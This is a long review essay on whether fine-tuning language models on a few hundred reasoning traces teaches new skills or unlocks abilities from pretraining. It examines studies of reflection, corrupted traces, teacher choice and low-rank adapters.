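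Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) came close to supplying the missing data in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on as few as 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and tested it on 256 competition problems. With 50 traces, the model solved an average of 19.3% of the problems per attempt, compared with 11.7% for the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. After the same training, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 scored about the same as the 72B model or lower.

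Du and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem but reported only the average score and the accuracy of the most common answer, which was 33.6% for the model trained on 50 traces. That model's pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 64, must be at least as high, because the most common answer is itself one of the sampled answers. They tested the untuned model only with the 20 traces in its prompt, and its most common answer was correct on 13.3% of the problems. That figure doesn't limit how high its pass@64 could be, because a model can find the right answer a few times in 64 but give a particular wrong answer more often. Reporting pass@64 for both models would have allowed a direct comparison.

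The best direct evidence for a small training set is still Sun and colleagues' comparison on AIME24. But each model had only eight attempts per problem, which is too few to show that it cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail eight times in a row about once in six. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate is very likely below 0.3%. Giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem would require about 31,000 solutions per model, no more than Yue and colleagues sampled from each of their models on the same exam.

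## How much reflection and long reasoning the training corpora already contain

If fine-tuning on a thousand traces only brings out a habit of checking work and starting over, the model must have learned that habit earlier. It should show the habit at least occasionally before fine-tuning, and its training corpus should contain text that could have taught it. Researchers can look for the habit in any model whose weights they have, but they can search the corpus only if the developer publishes it.

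### Recovering from planted mistakes

DeepSeek's report on R1 presents reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for it earlier in training. It tested 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from the OLMo 2 family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo 2 and publishes the models' training data.

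Ordinary answers contain too little reflection to measure easily, so the researchers tested models on solutions that already contained mistakes. For grade-school mathematics, they had DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, introduce small errors into correct worked solutions, leading to wrong answers. They gave a checkpoint the question and the flawed solution, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. They call a recovery in this test situational reflection because the mistake is someone else's, while their self-reflection test uses a flawed solution the model wrote itself. They built both tests from six existing question sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

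Checkpoints recovered from at least one planted mistake in 231 of the 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a question set, and from at least one of their own mistakes in 154. This test is easy to pass, because a single recovery was enough, even in a mathematics set with 8,223 flawed solutions. The trend with training compute is more informative. Accuracy on planted mistakes rose with the logarithm of compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six sets, and models also admitted errors openly more often. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that had seen 198 billion tokens, about 1% of what Qwen2.5 trained on, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

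To find out what the word "Wait," contributed, the researchers also tried no cue at all and a much stronger one, "Wait, I made a mistake". The three results fit a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A₁ + (1 − e) × A₀

Here e is how often the model responds to "Wait," by explicitly pointing out an error, A₁ is its accuracy when told that there is a mistake, and A₀ is its accuracy with no cue, counting only answers that don't mention an error. If e is 40%, A₁ is 60% and A₀ is 10%, the overall accuracy is 30%. The word therefore helps only when the model then points out an error, which it does more often as pretraining continues.

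Part of the trend probably arises because a checkpoint that has improved at grade-school mathematics can ignore a flawed solution and solve the problem afresh. The self-reflection test partly controls for this, since the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly. On those questions, compute has an average correlation of only about 0.36 with accuracy but about 0.72 with pointing out an error, so models seem to learn to point out errors well before they can correct them.

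The test also cues the model to object by supplying the word "Wait,". An objection often follows that word in ordinary writing, so a model that predicts text well will tend to produce one. In a long solution, the model has to determine when to stop and check without that cue.

### How often reflection appears unprompted

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a pretrained model reflects on its own work without a cue. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces did so in almost every answer.

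Zhu and colleagues then gave the pretrained model the beginning of one of the fine-tuned model's solutions, cut off just before a reflection. The pretrained model continued with a reflection in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that the ability was latent. The partial solution may also have encouraged imitation, because it is in the fine-tuned model's chatty style ("Okay, so I need to"), in which "wait" is a natural next word.

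By Li and Liu's definition, a behaviour that appears in one answer out of 170 is easily within reach, and making it common counts as elicitation. But solving an AIME problem may take several well-timed reflections. If a problem takes five, and each has an independent 18.6% chance of appearing, the model will produce all five about once in 4,500 attempts.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the pretrained model's internal activations differ between points where a reflection follows and other points. They calculated the average difference and steered the model by strengthening that direction in its activations while it worked. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and its score on AIME24 from 3.9% to 16.1%, with no change to the weights. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.7% and 55.8%, so steering closed about a quarter of the gap on each test.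 The comparison is rough because DeepSeek started from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering also slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA.

This is better evidence of latent competence than the 0.6% rate, because the model gave better answers as well as reflecting more often. But Zhu and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's traces to find the direction in the pretrained model, and most of the gap remained.

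### From web pages to model-written traces

Mathematics on the web mostly shows finished arguments rather than the false starts that came before them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for four behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. The behaviours were verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). Even in these collections, verification and backtracking were infrequent.

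A behaviour found in only one document out of 10,000 would still appear in 100,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit self-reflection in models that had learned from ordinary web text. When they tested an OLMo 2 checkpoint from the first stage of pretraining on general knowledge, it wrote "Wait, what? I thought it was Louisiana?", which sounds more like someone replying to a post than someone checking a proof. Forum arguments are therefore a plausible source, but this is only a guess because the researchers didn't trace the behaviour to particular documents.

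Developers deliberately add reasoning to later training stages. OLMo 2's mid-training corpus includes 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to detect whether a model trained on a given text. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote much of the portion's synthetic mathematics, and the portion also includes GSM8K's training problems. Neither model is a reasoning model, so their text probably consists of ordinary worked solutions rather than long traces.

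The next generation of models trained directly on long traces. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix, including nine sets of synthetic "thinking" data. The largest are QwQ's traces and a general reasoning mix, with about 1.9 billion tokens each. Others draw on Gemini traces, Nvidia's Nemotron collection and the OpenThoughts2 dataset. Together the nine sets contain about 8.3 billion tokens, more than 600 times as many as LIMO's entire training set.

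This changes what "latent from pretraining" means. Suppose a developer mid-trains a model on billions of tokens of QwQ's traces, and a researcher then fine-tunes it on 400 similar traces. The 400 traces may well unlock something, but whatever they unlock came from the earlier distillation. Both stages train the model to predict the same kind of text, though only the first counts as part of making the base model.

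Kopiczko and colleagues suggested that repeating 400 traces may bring out abilities Olmo3-7B already had. If they started from the released base model, it had already trained on many such traces during mid-training. This concern doesn't apply to the short program that took Olmo3 32B to 72% on grade-school problems, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a checkpoint from before mid-training.

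The contents of Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus are mostly unknown. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have trained on R1's traces. But Alibaba hasn't published the part of the corpus that its own models wrote, so outsiders can't count how often that text includes a check or revision of a step. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pretraining may explain why Qwen models improve more than Llama models under reinforcement learning, but it describes the details of both families' pretraining as opaque. The claim that LIMO's traces unlocked something from pretraining therefore depends on a corpus that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect.

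### Giving Llama the missing habits

Researchers can also change a corpus and see what happens. Gandhi and colleagues first compared two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama.

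The researchers then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. After priming with sets that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the behaviours. Solutions filled with placeholder tokens to the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. So the benefit came from the behaviours in the examples rather than their length.

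Because the priming examples all came from one game, Gandhi and colleagues also tried a broader intervention. They selected OpenWebMath documents that contained the four behaviours, and a control group that mostly lacked them. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions followed by thoughts and answers, keeping the behaviours present or absent as before. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the behaviour-rich text again matched Qwen, while the one trained on the control text showed only limited improvement.

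This is good evidence that training on text about mathematics and training on examples of checking have different effects. It is less clearly evidence about pretraining, because "fine-tuning" would be an equally accurate name for the intervention. The set of 8.3 million tokens is similar in size to the LIMO and s1K sets, and a stronger model had rewritten it into something like reasoning traces. The result shows that a small amount of text can make a model use behaviours that it rarely showed before, which is what both sides say happened to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

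*OctoThinker* describes a much larger intervention on Llama-3.2-3B, which under reinforcement learning had started writing its final answer immediately and then repeating itself until it reached its token limit. Wang and colleagues mid-trained the model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages that a larger Llama model had cleaned up. They then trained three copies on 20 billion tokens each. The first copy's data included 30% long traces, mainly from DeepSeek's reasoning models, the second's included 30% short worked solutions, and the third's included some of both.

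| Llama-3.2-3B, before reinforcement learning | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 |
| Then the mix with long traces | 56.1 | 25.8 |
| Then the mix with short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 |
| Then the mix with both | 64.4 | 30.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 200 billion tokens, and the long traces seemed to add little. But after reinforcement learning, the copy trained on long traces did best, about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The others were slightly behind, especially on hard problems. In a separate experiment, checkpoints from 70 billion and 100 billion tokens into mid-training scored similarly, but the later one improved more under reinforcement learning.

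Both results show that a corpus can give a model abilities that ordinary tests miss until later training uses them. This supports the general idea of latent ability, and it means that test scores before fine-tuning, which are nearly all we have for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, may underestimate what the model has learned. But the abilities here came from mid-training that included billions of tokens of long traces, and reinforcement learning may draw on them differently than fine-tuning on a thousand examples does.

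### The same data early or late

A more direct test is to pretrain several models from scratch, giving some of them reasoning data at the start and others only later. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* with 8-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. The baseline got no dedicated reasoning data, while for three others such data made up 20% of the corpus. One of the three received 1.2 million high-quality examples, mostly long traces, from Guha and colleagues' OpenThoughts project. Another received a more varied 336-billion-token collection of uneven quality, and the third received both.

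The group then fine-tuned all four models on the high-quality examples and gave one copy of the baseline twice as much fine-tuning to see whether it could catch up. The table's averages after fine-tuning also include an instruction-following test. They are lower than the averages after pretraining because the tests were harder.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Code (%) |
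|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 |
| None, with double fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 |
| High-quality examples | 55.0 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. (They measure the benefit of doubling against a baseline average of 26.6%, which is lower than the 29.9% in the table, their score for fine-tuning on the high-quality examples.) After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both collections still led the baseline on AIME24, 45.2% to 12.3%.

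The conclusion is well supported for the varied collection but much less so for the high-quality examples. In mathematics, the baseline with double fine-tuning came within 2.5 points of the model that had seen those examples in pretraining. It scored slightly higher in science and stayed far behind only in code. It also did this with less reasoning text, since the other model's pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data and must have repeated the 1.2 million examples many times. For mathematical reasoning of this kind, when a model sees the traces seems to matter less than how much varied reasoning it sees in total.

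The last two rows of the table show another delayed effect. Adding the high-quality examples to the varied collection made no difference to the average after pretraining, but it raised the average after fine-tuning by more than four points. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect that fine-tuning unlocks. Since they fine-tuned on the same high-quality examples, some of the gain may come from the model having already seen them in pretraining.

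### Reflection in protein models

One experiment outside language suggests that reflection may have to come from pretraining. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, trained models to infer the amino acid sequence of a peptide, a short piece of protein, from the masses of its fragments. The usual vocabulary for this task consists of amino acids, so a model's output can't indicate doubt. They added a "reflect" token and put errors into the training sequences, each followed by that token and the correct amino acid. They trained the model to respond to the errors but not to produce them.

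Models pretrained this way used the token in 2.3% to 4.5% of their outputs, depending on how many training sequences contained errors. A model given standard pretraining and then fine-tuned on sequences with errors never used it. On mouse proteins, that model identified 44.3% of peptides exactly, no better than with standard training alone. A model pretrained with the same kind of errors identified 48.5%, and making the errors more confusing and more frequent raised this to 53.3%.

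Reflection itself explains little of the gain. In the model that used the token most, only 12.7% of reflections corrected a mistake, so corrections affected roughly one output in 175. Most reflections repeated the original amino acid. Zhang and colleagues also found that the changing errors kept the model from overfitting its training data, which probably accounts for much more of the improvement.

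These small networks, trained for one task, are only loosely comparable to language models. The standard version's training data contained no token for doubt, whereas a language model's pretraining data contains many examples of people changing their minds. Gandhi and colleagues needed only a small fine-tuning set to make Llama backtrack. The protein result fits the idea that fine-tuning must build on something the model has already learned, but it is a single failed attempt, and longer or different fine-tuning might have succeeded.

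### What a source in the corpus leaves open

Fine-tuning on LIMO's traces almost certainly didn't introduce Qwen2.5 to the idea of checking an answer. Smaller Qwen2.5 base models already do it occasionally, OLMo 2 models do it early in pretraining when given a cue, and even ordinary web text contains examples.

A corpus can contain examples of a behaviour without showing how to use it well. Someone who corrects a claim on a forum makes one objection to it. In a long trace, the same writer may make dozens of checks, and has to decide which intermediate results to doubt, how far to go back and when to stop. A model could learn each of these moves from scattered documents, yet fine-tuning could be its first exposure to them combined over thousands of tokens.

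Akter and colleagues' models could be used to test whether the "thousand examples" effect depends on reasoning data in pretraining, because their pretraining differs in a known way. The group fine-tuned them on 4.8 million samples, far too many to imitate LIMO or s1, so the test would mean fine-tuning the same models on only 800 traces. If the baseline improved as sharply as the others, model-written reasoning in the corpus couldn't be the explanation. If only the others improved, it would seem much more likely that the small training set draws on what the models learned in pretraining.

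## What in a reasoning trace does the teaching

Researchers can also test what the traces contribute by deliberately corrupting them and measuring how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains. If fine-tuning only unlocks an ability the model already has, the traces serve as a cue, so their form should matter and errors in their mathematics should do little harm. If fine-tuning teaches the model something new, those errors should make it perform worse.

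### Training on damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which LIMO and s1 also started from, on 4,618 correct solutions by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, nearly six times as many examples as LIMO used. They then trained fresh copies of the model on altered versions of these traces, or on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives average scores on MATH500, AIME24 and two other competition sets.

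| Training traces | Average (%) | Change from intact traces (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2 | −12.1 |
| Intact and correct | 66.3 | |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | −3.2 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | −2.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | −4.3 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | −63.6 |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0 | −3.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −10.2 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −16.8 |
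| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 | −21.8 |

(The paper gives the untuned model's average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

For the last three rows, another model split each trace into steps at every check of a result or change of approach. The changes affected only the thinking and left the written-up solution after it intact. So the model trained with all steps deleted still saw thousands of correct solutions, yet it performed worse than before training.

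Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of its steps has little effect. The student models picked up the surface habits of reasoning even from badly damaged traces. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other traces would write "Case 2" without a Case 1. These habits weren't enough to improve accuracy. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student scored 53.5%, slightly below the untuned model, even though it used reflection keywords 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much.

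Li, Cao and colleagues subtitled the first version of their paper "Structure, not content, is what matters!" but dropped the subtitle when they published the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### The order of steps is information too

These results are a good argument for unlocking. Training on traces with wrong answers still produced about three quarters of the 12-point gain, as did training on traces without reflection keywords. If the student had been learning mathematics from the traces, randomising 70% of the digits should have eliminated the gain. It didn't, so the student must have supplied most of the arithmetic itself.

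But the results for random digits don't show that content is irrelevant. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random replacement matches it one time in ten. Any particular wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The signal is weaker than these percentages suggest, since the numbers that a digit depends on are mostly random too. Still, a student that writes the most probable digit can calculate. When all the digits are random, no signal is left, and the student learns to treat numbers as noise.

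A model that falls ten points below its starting score, as at the bottom of the table, has learned something harmful rather than merely failed to learn. In this case, it has learned to write steps that don't follow from one another. The size of the drop therefore doesn't directly measure what intact traces contribute. The drop also makes it harder to argue that a few thousand traces can't teach a model to reason well, since they can teach it to reason badly.

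Structure and content are also harder to separate than the subtitle implied, because the order of the steps shows a student model when to check a result and when to change course. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 825 tokens per answer on AIME24 and used essentially no reflection keywords. After training on the intact traces, it averaged 15,902 tokens and 261 keywords. Training on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath instead lowered its AIME24 score from 16.7% to 13.3% and its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. So the intact traces supplied a way of working that the model didn't use by default, but the experiment can't show whether it could have worked that way without them.

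The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. On AIME24, the model solved 5 of the 30 problems before training, 12 after training on intact traces and 9 after training on wrong answers. A difference of three problems is too small to show much about the harm from wrong answers.

### Wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning

Sorting traces by their final answers is a crude test of whether correct content matters, because a wrong answer may come from a single slip and a right one can follow invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that, in models trained on valid traces for grade-school problems, right answers came with invalid reasoning more often as the problems grew harder than those in training. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and failed only when compared with the relationships stated in the problem.

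With that caution, the finding about wrong answers has held up in a larger experiment. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong solutions. They fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On five mathematics tests, the models trained only on wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much as those trained only on correct ones.

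These models also improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to them, almost matching the 36.4% it reached after training on correct ones. It didn't learn the answers from its training data, since those solutions were wrong. But the two training sets also differ in difficulty, because harder problems produce more wrong solutions. Practice on harder problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

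Yu, Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger base models only on problems that each had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, 444 problems for one and 643 for the other. The models still improved on other tests, which new knowledge about how to solve the training problems can hardly explain. The researchers propose that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. This rules out the simplest version of the view that fine-tuning teaches something new, but under their proposal the model still learns something new.

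Correct content matters more on a task that the student model can barely do. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small base models on a larger model's solutions to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. All three models scored near zero before fine-tuning.

| Student | After wrong solutions (%) | After correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
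| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 34 |

The wrong solutions still helped a good deal, but only about half as much. Countdown may be unusual, because a failed attempt never shows a combination that reaches the target. Even so, we would expect this result if a student model can correct for errors only where it already has some competence.

On the MATH dataset, Chandra and colleagues found that training on model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human ones, even when the model-written solutions had wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B reached at most 17% after training on human solutions and 23% after training on model-written ones. The untuned models assigned higher probability to the model-written text, and training on model paraphrases of the human solutions also raised scores. Chandra and colleagues infer that examples work better when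 they resemble what the model being trained would already write. That fits unlocking well, since such examples require less change in the model.

### Ten examples for a small model

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most sceptical case, arguing that fine-tuning small models mostly teaches them to imitate the format of a solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step-by-step solutions written by its instruction-tuned version, ten for each of five tests, and then damaged the solutions in several ways.

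| Ten training examples | Average on five tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled text | 51.6 |
| Solutions that don't match the problem | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't teach college mathematics, so the base model must have had most of this ability already. Training on 2,500 examples per subject worked no better than training on ten. The experiment is strong evidence of unlocking, but the skill it unlocked was more ordinary than the one at issue. The solutions were conventional, and Yang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study self-correction. When they used ten of DeepSeek-R1's much longer traces instead, the student model did worse than it had with solutions from a related model. They suggest that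 so few long traces may overwhelm a small model.

Content also mattered more than the emphasis on format suggests. Mismatched solutions had the right format but produced only about a third of the gain from correct ones.

The same recipe did little for weaker base models. On a slightly larger group of tests, DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6% to 11.2%. Some of these starting scores may reflect a poor prompt more than a lack of ability, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.4% on MATH500 here but 13% in Chandra and colleagues' tests. Still, learning a format can only help a model that already has the knowledge to use it.

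### Reinforcement learning after bad examples

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) asked whether bad examples still matter if reinforcement learning follows. They inserted errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, into up to 6,913 grade-school math solutions, and usually carried each error through to the answer. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data, which differed in the type and position of the errors and the share of solutions that contained them. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct.

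The model solved 43.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on undamaged solutions. When every solution was damaged, it averaged 13.8%, below the untuned model's 22.0% in a single attempt. Errors did far more harm here than in the experiments with naturally occurring mistakes. One likely reason is that each damaged version repeated a single type of error in the same position, so the model could learn the error as a rule. Natural mistakes vary, and the patterns those solutions share are mostly correct.

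Reinforcement learning then brought the model back to about 60%, whatever the share of damaged solutions. Without fine-tuning first, the model reached only 35.0%. When it was first fine-tuned on just eight three-line examples, each a simple addition with a wrong sum, it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% when it was first fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form from fine-tuning and discovers the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

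Eight false sums contain no useful mathematics, so fine-tuning on them can only have given this model a cue. The form may have mattered partly because the grading accepted only answers that followed an exact pattern. With one attempt per problem, the form-only examples added as many as 39 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, but with 32 attempts they added less than 10.

Reinforcement learning may not have discovered anything new either. OLMo 2's mid-training corpus includes GSM8K's training problems, so the 1-billion-parameter model had already practised on them if it trained on the same mix. The solutions were also short, so the experiment doesn't show that eight examples could prepare a model to manage thousands of tokens of reasoning, or that the form of a long trace is as free of content as the form of a short one.

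### Two teachers, the same problems

If traces were only a cue, it shouldn't matter much which strong model wrote them. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared traces from two teachers on the same set of about 500,000 problems. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained four base models on each teacher's set.

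| Student | R1 traces, average of five tests (%) | gpt-oss traces, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Every student did better with gpt-oss as the teacher than with R1, even after longer training and with more room for answers. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teachers reason. About 33% of the steps in R1's traces propose a new approach, compared with 23% for gpt-oss, which uses more steps to follow an idea through. The students picked up these habits, and those trained on R1's traces often moved from one idea to the next without finishing any.

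Two further experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random 10% of the steps hurt models trained on gpt-oss traces more than models trained on R1 traces, as expected if many of R1's steps are unnecessary. Removing the R1 traces with the most frequent branching raised average scores by up to 3.6 points. Removing the longest traces lowered scores, so the gain didn't come from removing long traces.

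The filter that worked best here dropped traces in which many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Ye and colleagues had rewarded tentative words such as "perhaps" when selecting LIMO's solutions. The right amount of hesitation may differ between 800 traces and 500,000, but more hesitation isn't always better.

The result is consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' view that structure matters, but it fits less well with the idea that structure only switches on abilities the student already has. Both teachers' traces show long reasoning with checks and changes of approach, yet the students learned measurably different ways of working. The result also conflicts with the preference for familiar text. The students found R1's traces much easier to predict, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss, but learned less from them. On average, each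 gpt-oss token contained more information that the students couldn't already predict, and some of it was evidently useful.

Distillation can also copy the wrong things. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled students copy a teacher's wordiness but not the way it matches effort to difficulty. This can't be true of every student, because Li, Cao and colleagues' model wrote about four times as much on AIME24 as on the easier MATH500.

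### Training on the model's own traces

All these experiments use a teacher, so they can't fully distinguish between what the student learned and what it already knew. A more direct control would fine-tune a model on its own correct traces, matched to the teacher's in number and length. Such traces add no outside knowledge except which attempts were correct. If training on them produced the same gain as training on the teacher's traces, unlocking would be the natural explanation.

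Training a model on its own output can raise its scores. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from six models, restricting which tokens the models could choose, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without checking whether they were correct. All six improved on a coding benchmark. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, science and coding for Qwen3 models that trained on solutions they had checked themselves, but warns that this can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes.

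*π²* (2026) has a more informative comparison, on questions that require reasoning over long documents. The student, GPT-OSS-20B, can work at low or high reasoning effort. At low effort, its average score rose from 37.95 to 42.35 after training on its own traces and to 42.23 after training on traces from larger teachers. At high effort, training on its own traces brought no improvement. The paper's explanation is that a model working at high effort already uses its own patterns of thought, so only a stronger teacher's traces can add anything new. On this account, a model's own traces can produce the whole gain, but only when the model isn't already using everything it has.

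*Hint Tuning* (2026) found that training a model on its own traces worked much better than training it on DeepSeek-R1's. The paper suggests that a stronger model's notation and level of detail force the student to adapt its style while also improving its ability. But DeepSeek had already distilled the students from R1. One of them scored at most 52.5% on AIME24 after training on up to 2,000 examples, slightly below the 55.8% that Zhu and colleagues reported for the same distilled model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about preserving an ability than about acquiring one.

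All of these students had already had post-training, and several were reasoning models, so their own traces already contained these habits. For a model without post-training, the closest comparison is with reinforcement learning, which also learns from the model's own successful attempts. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that training on a small number of teacher-written examples can beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. The distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress. This suggests that teacher traces supply something a model doesn't readily find in its own attempts, although longer or better reinforcement learning might have found it. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, a student given only reasoning patterns improved on the easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much like a model trained by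 reinforcement learning.

Nobody seems to have published the matched control for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the matching would be difficult. The model's own answers are short and hardly ever include reflection, so ordinary sampling would yield few correct traces as long as those QwQ or R1 writes. Researchers could train on its short correct answers instead, but a poor result might then be due only to their length. They could also prompt the model to keep checking its work and collect the long solutions that succeed. If a reasonable number of attempts produced a thousand of these, and training on them matched the LIMO or s1 result, it would be hard to argue that the teacher had taught the model how to reason.

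## How little has to change in the weights

Researchers can also measure or restrict how much fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Supporters of the unlocking view argue that an ability as broad as competition mathematics must take a lot of storage, so if a very small change to the weights brings most of the improvement, the model must already have had the ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* calls this the parametric view and restates it in terms of program length. The argument depends on what "small" means, and on whether the evidence comes from fine-tuning on traces or from reinforcement learning.

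### A rank-1 adapter trained on s1's problems

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves such a matrix, W, frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. Training adjusts only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, and its rank-1 adapter has 10,000, or 0.04% as many.

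At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. For an input x, the product Ax is one number, which measures how far x points in the direction given by A. The adapter multiplies B by this number and adds the result to the output. It can therefore detect one feature of the input and make one fixed change to the output, scaled by the strength of that feature.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added 448 rank-1 LoRA adapters to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, seven in each layer. They trained the adapters for five passes over s1K-1.1, the version of the s1 dataset with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on the same data.

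| Test | Untuned (%) | Rank-1 adapters (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

On AIME24, these scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems, so the adapters fell only three problems short of full fine-tuning.

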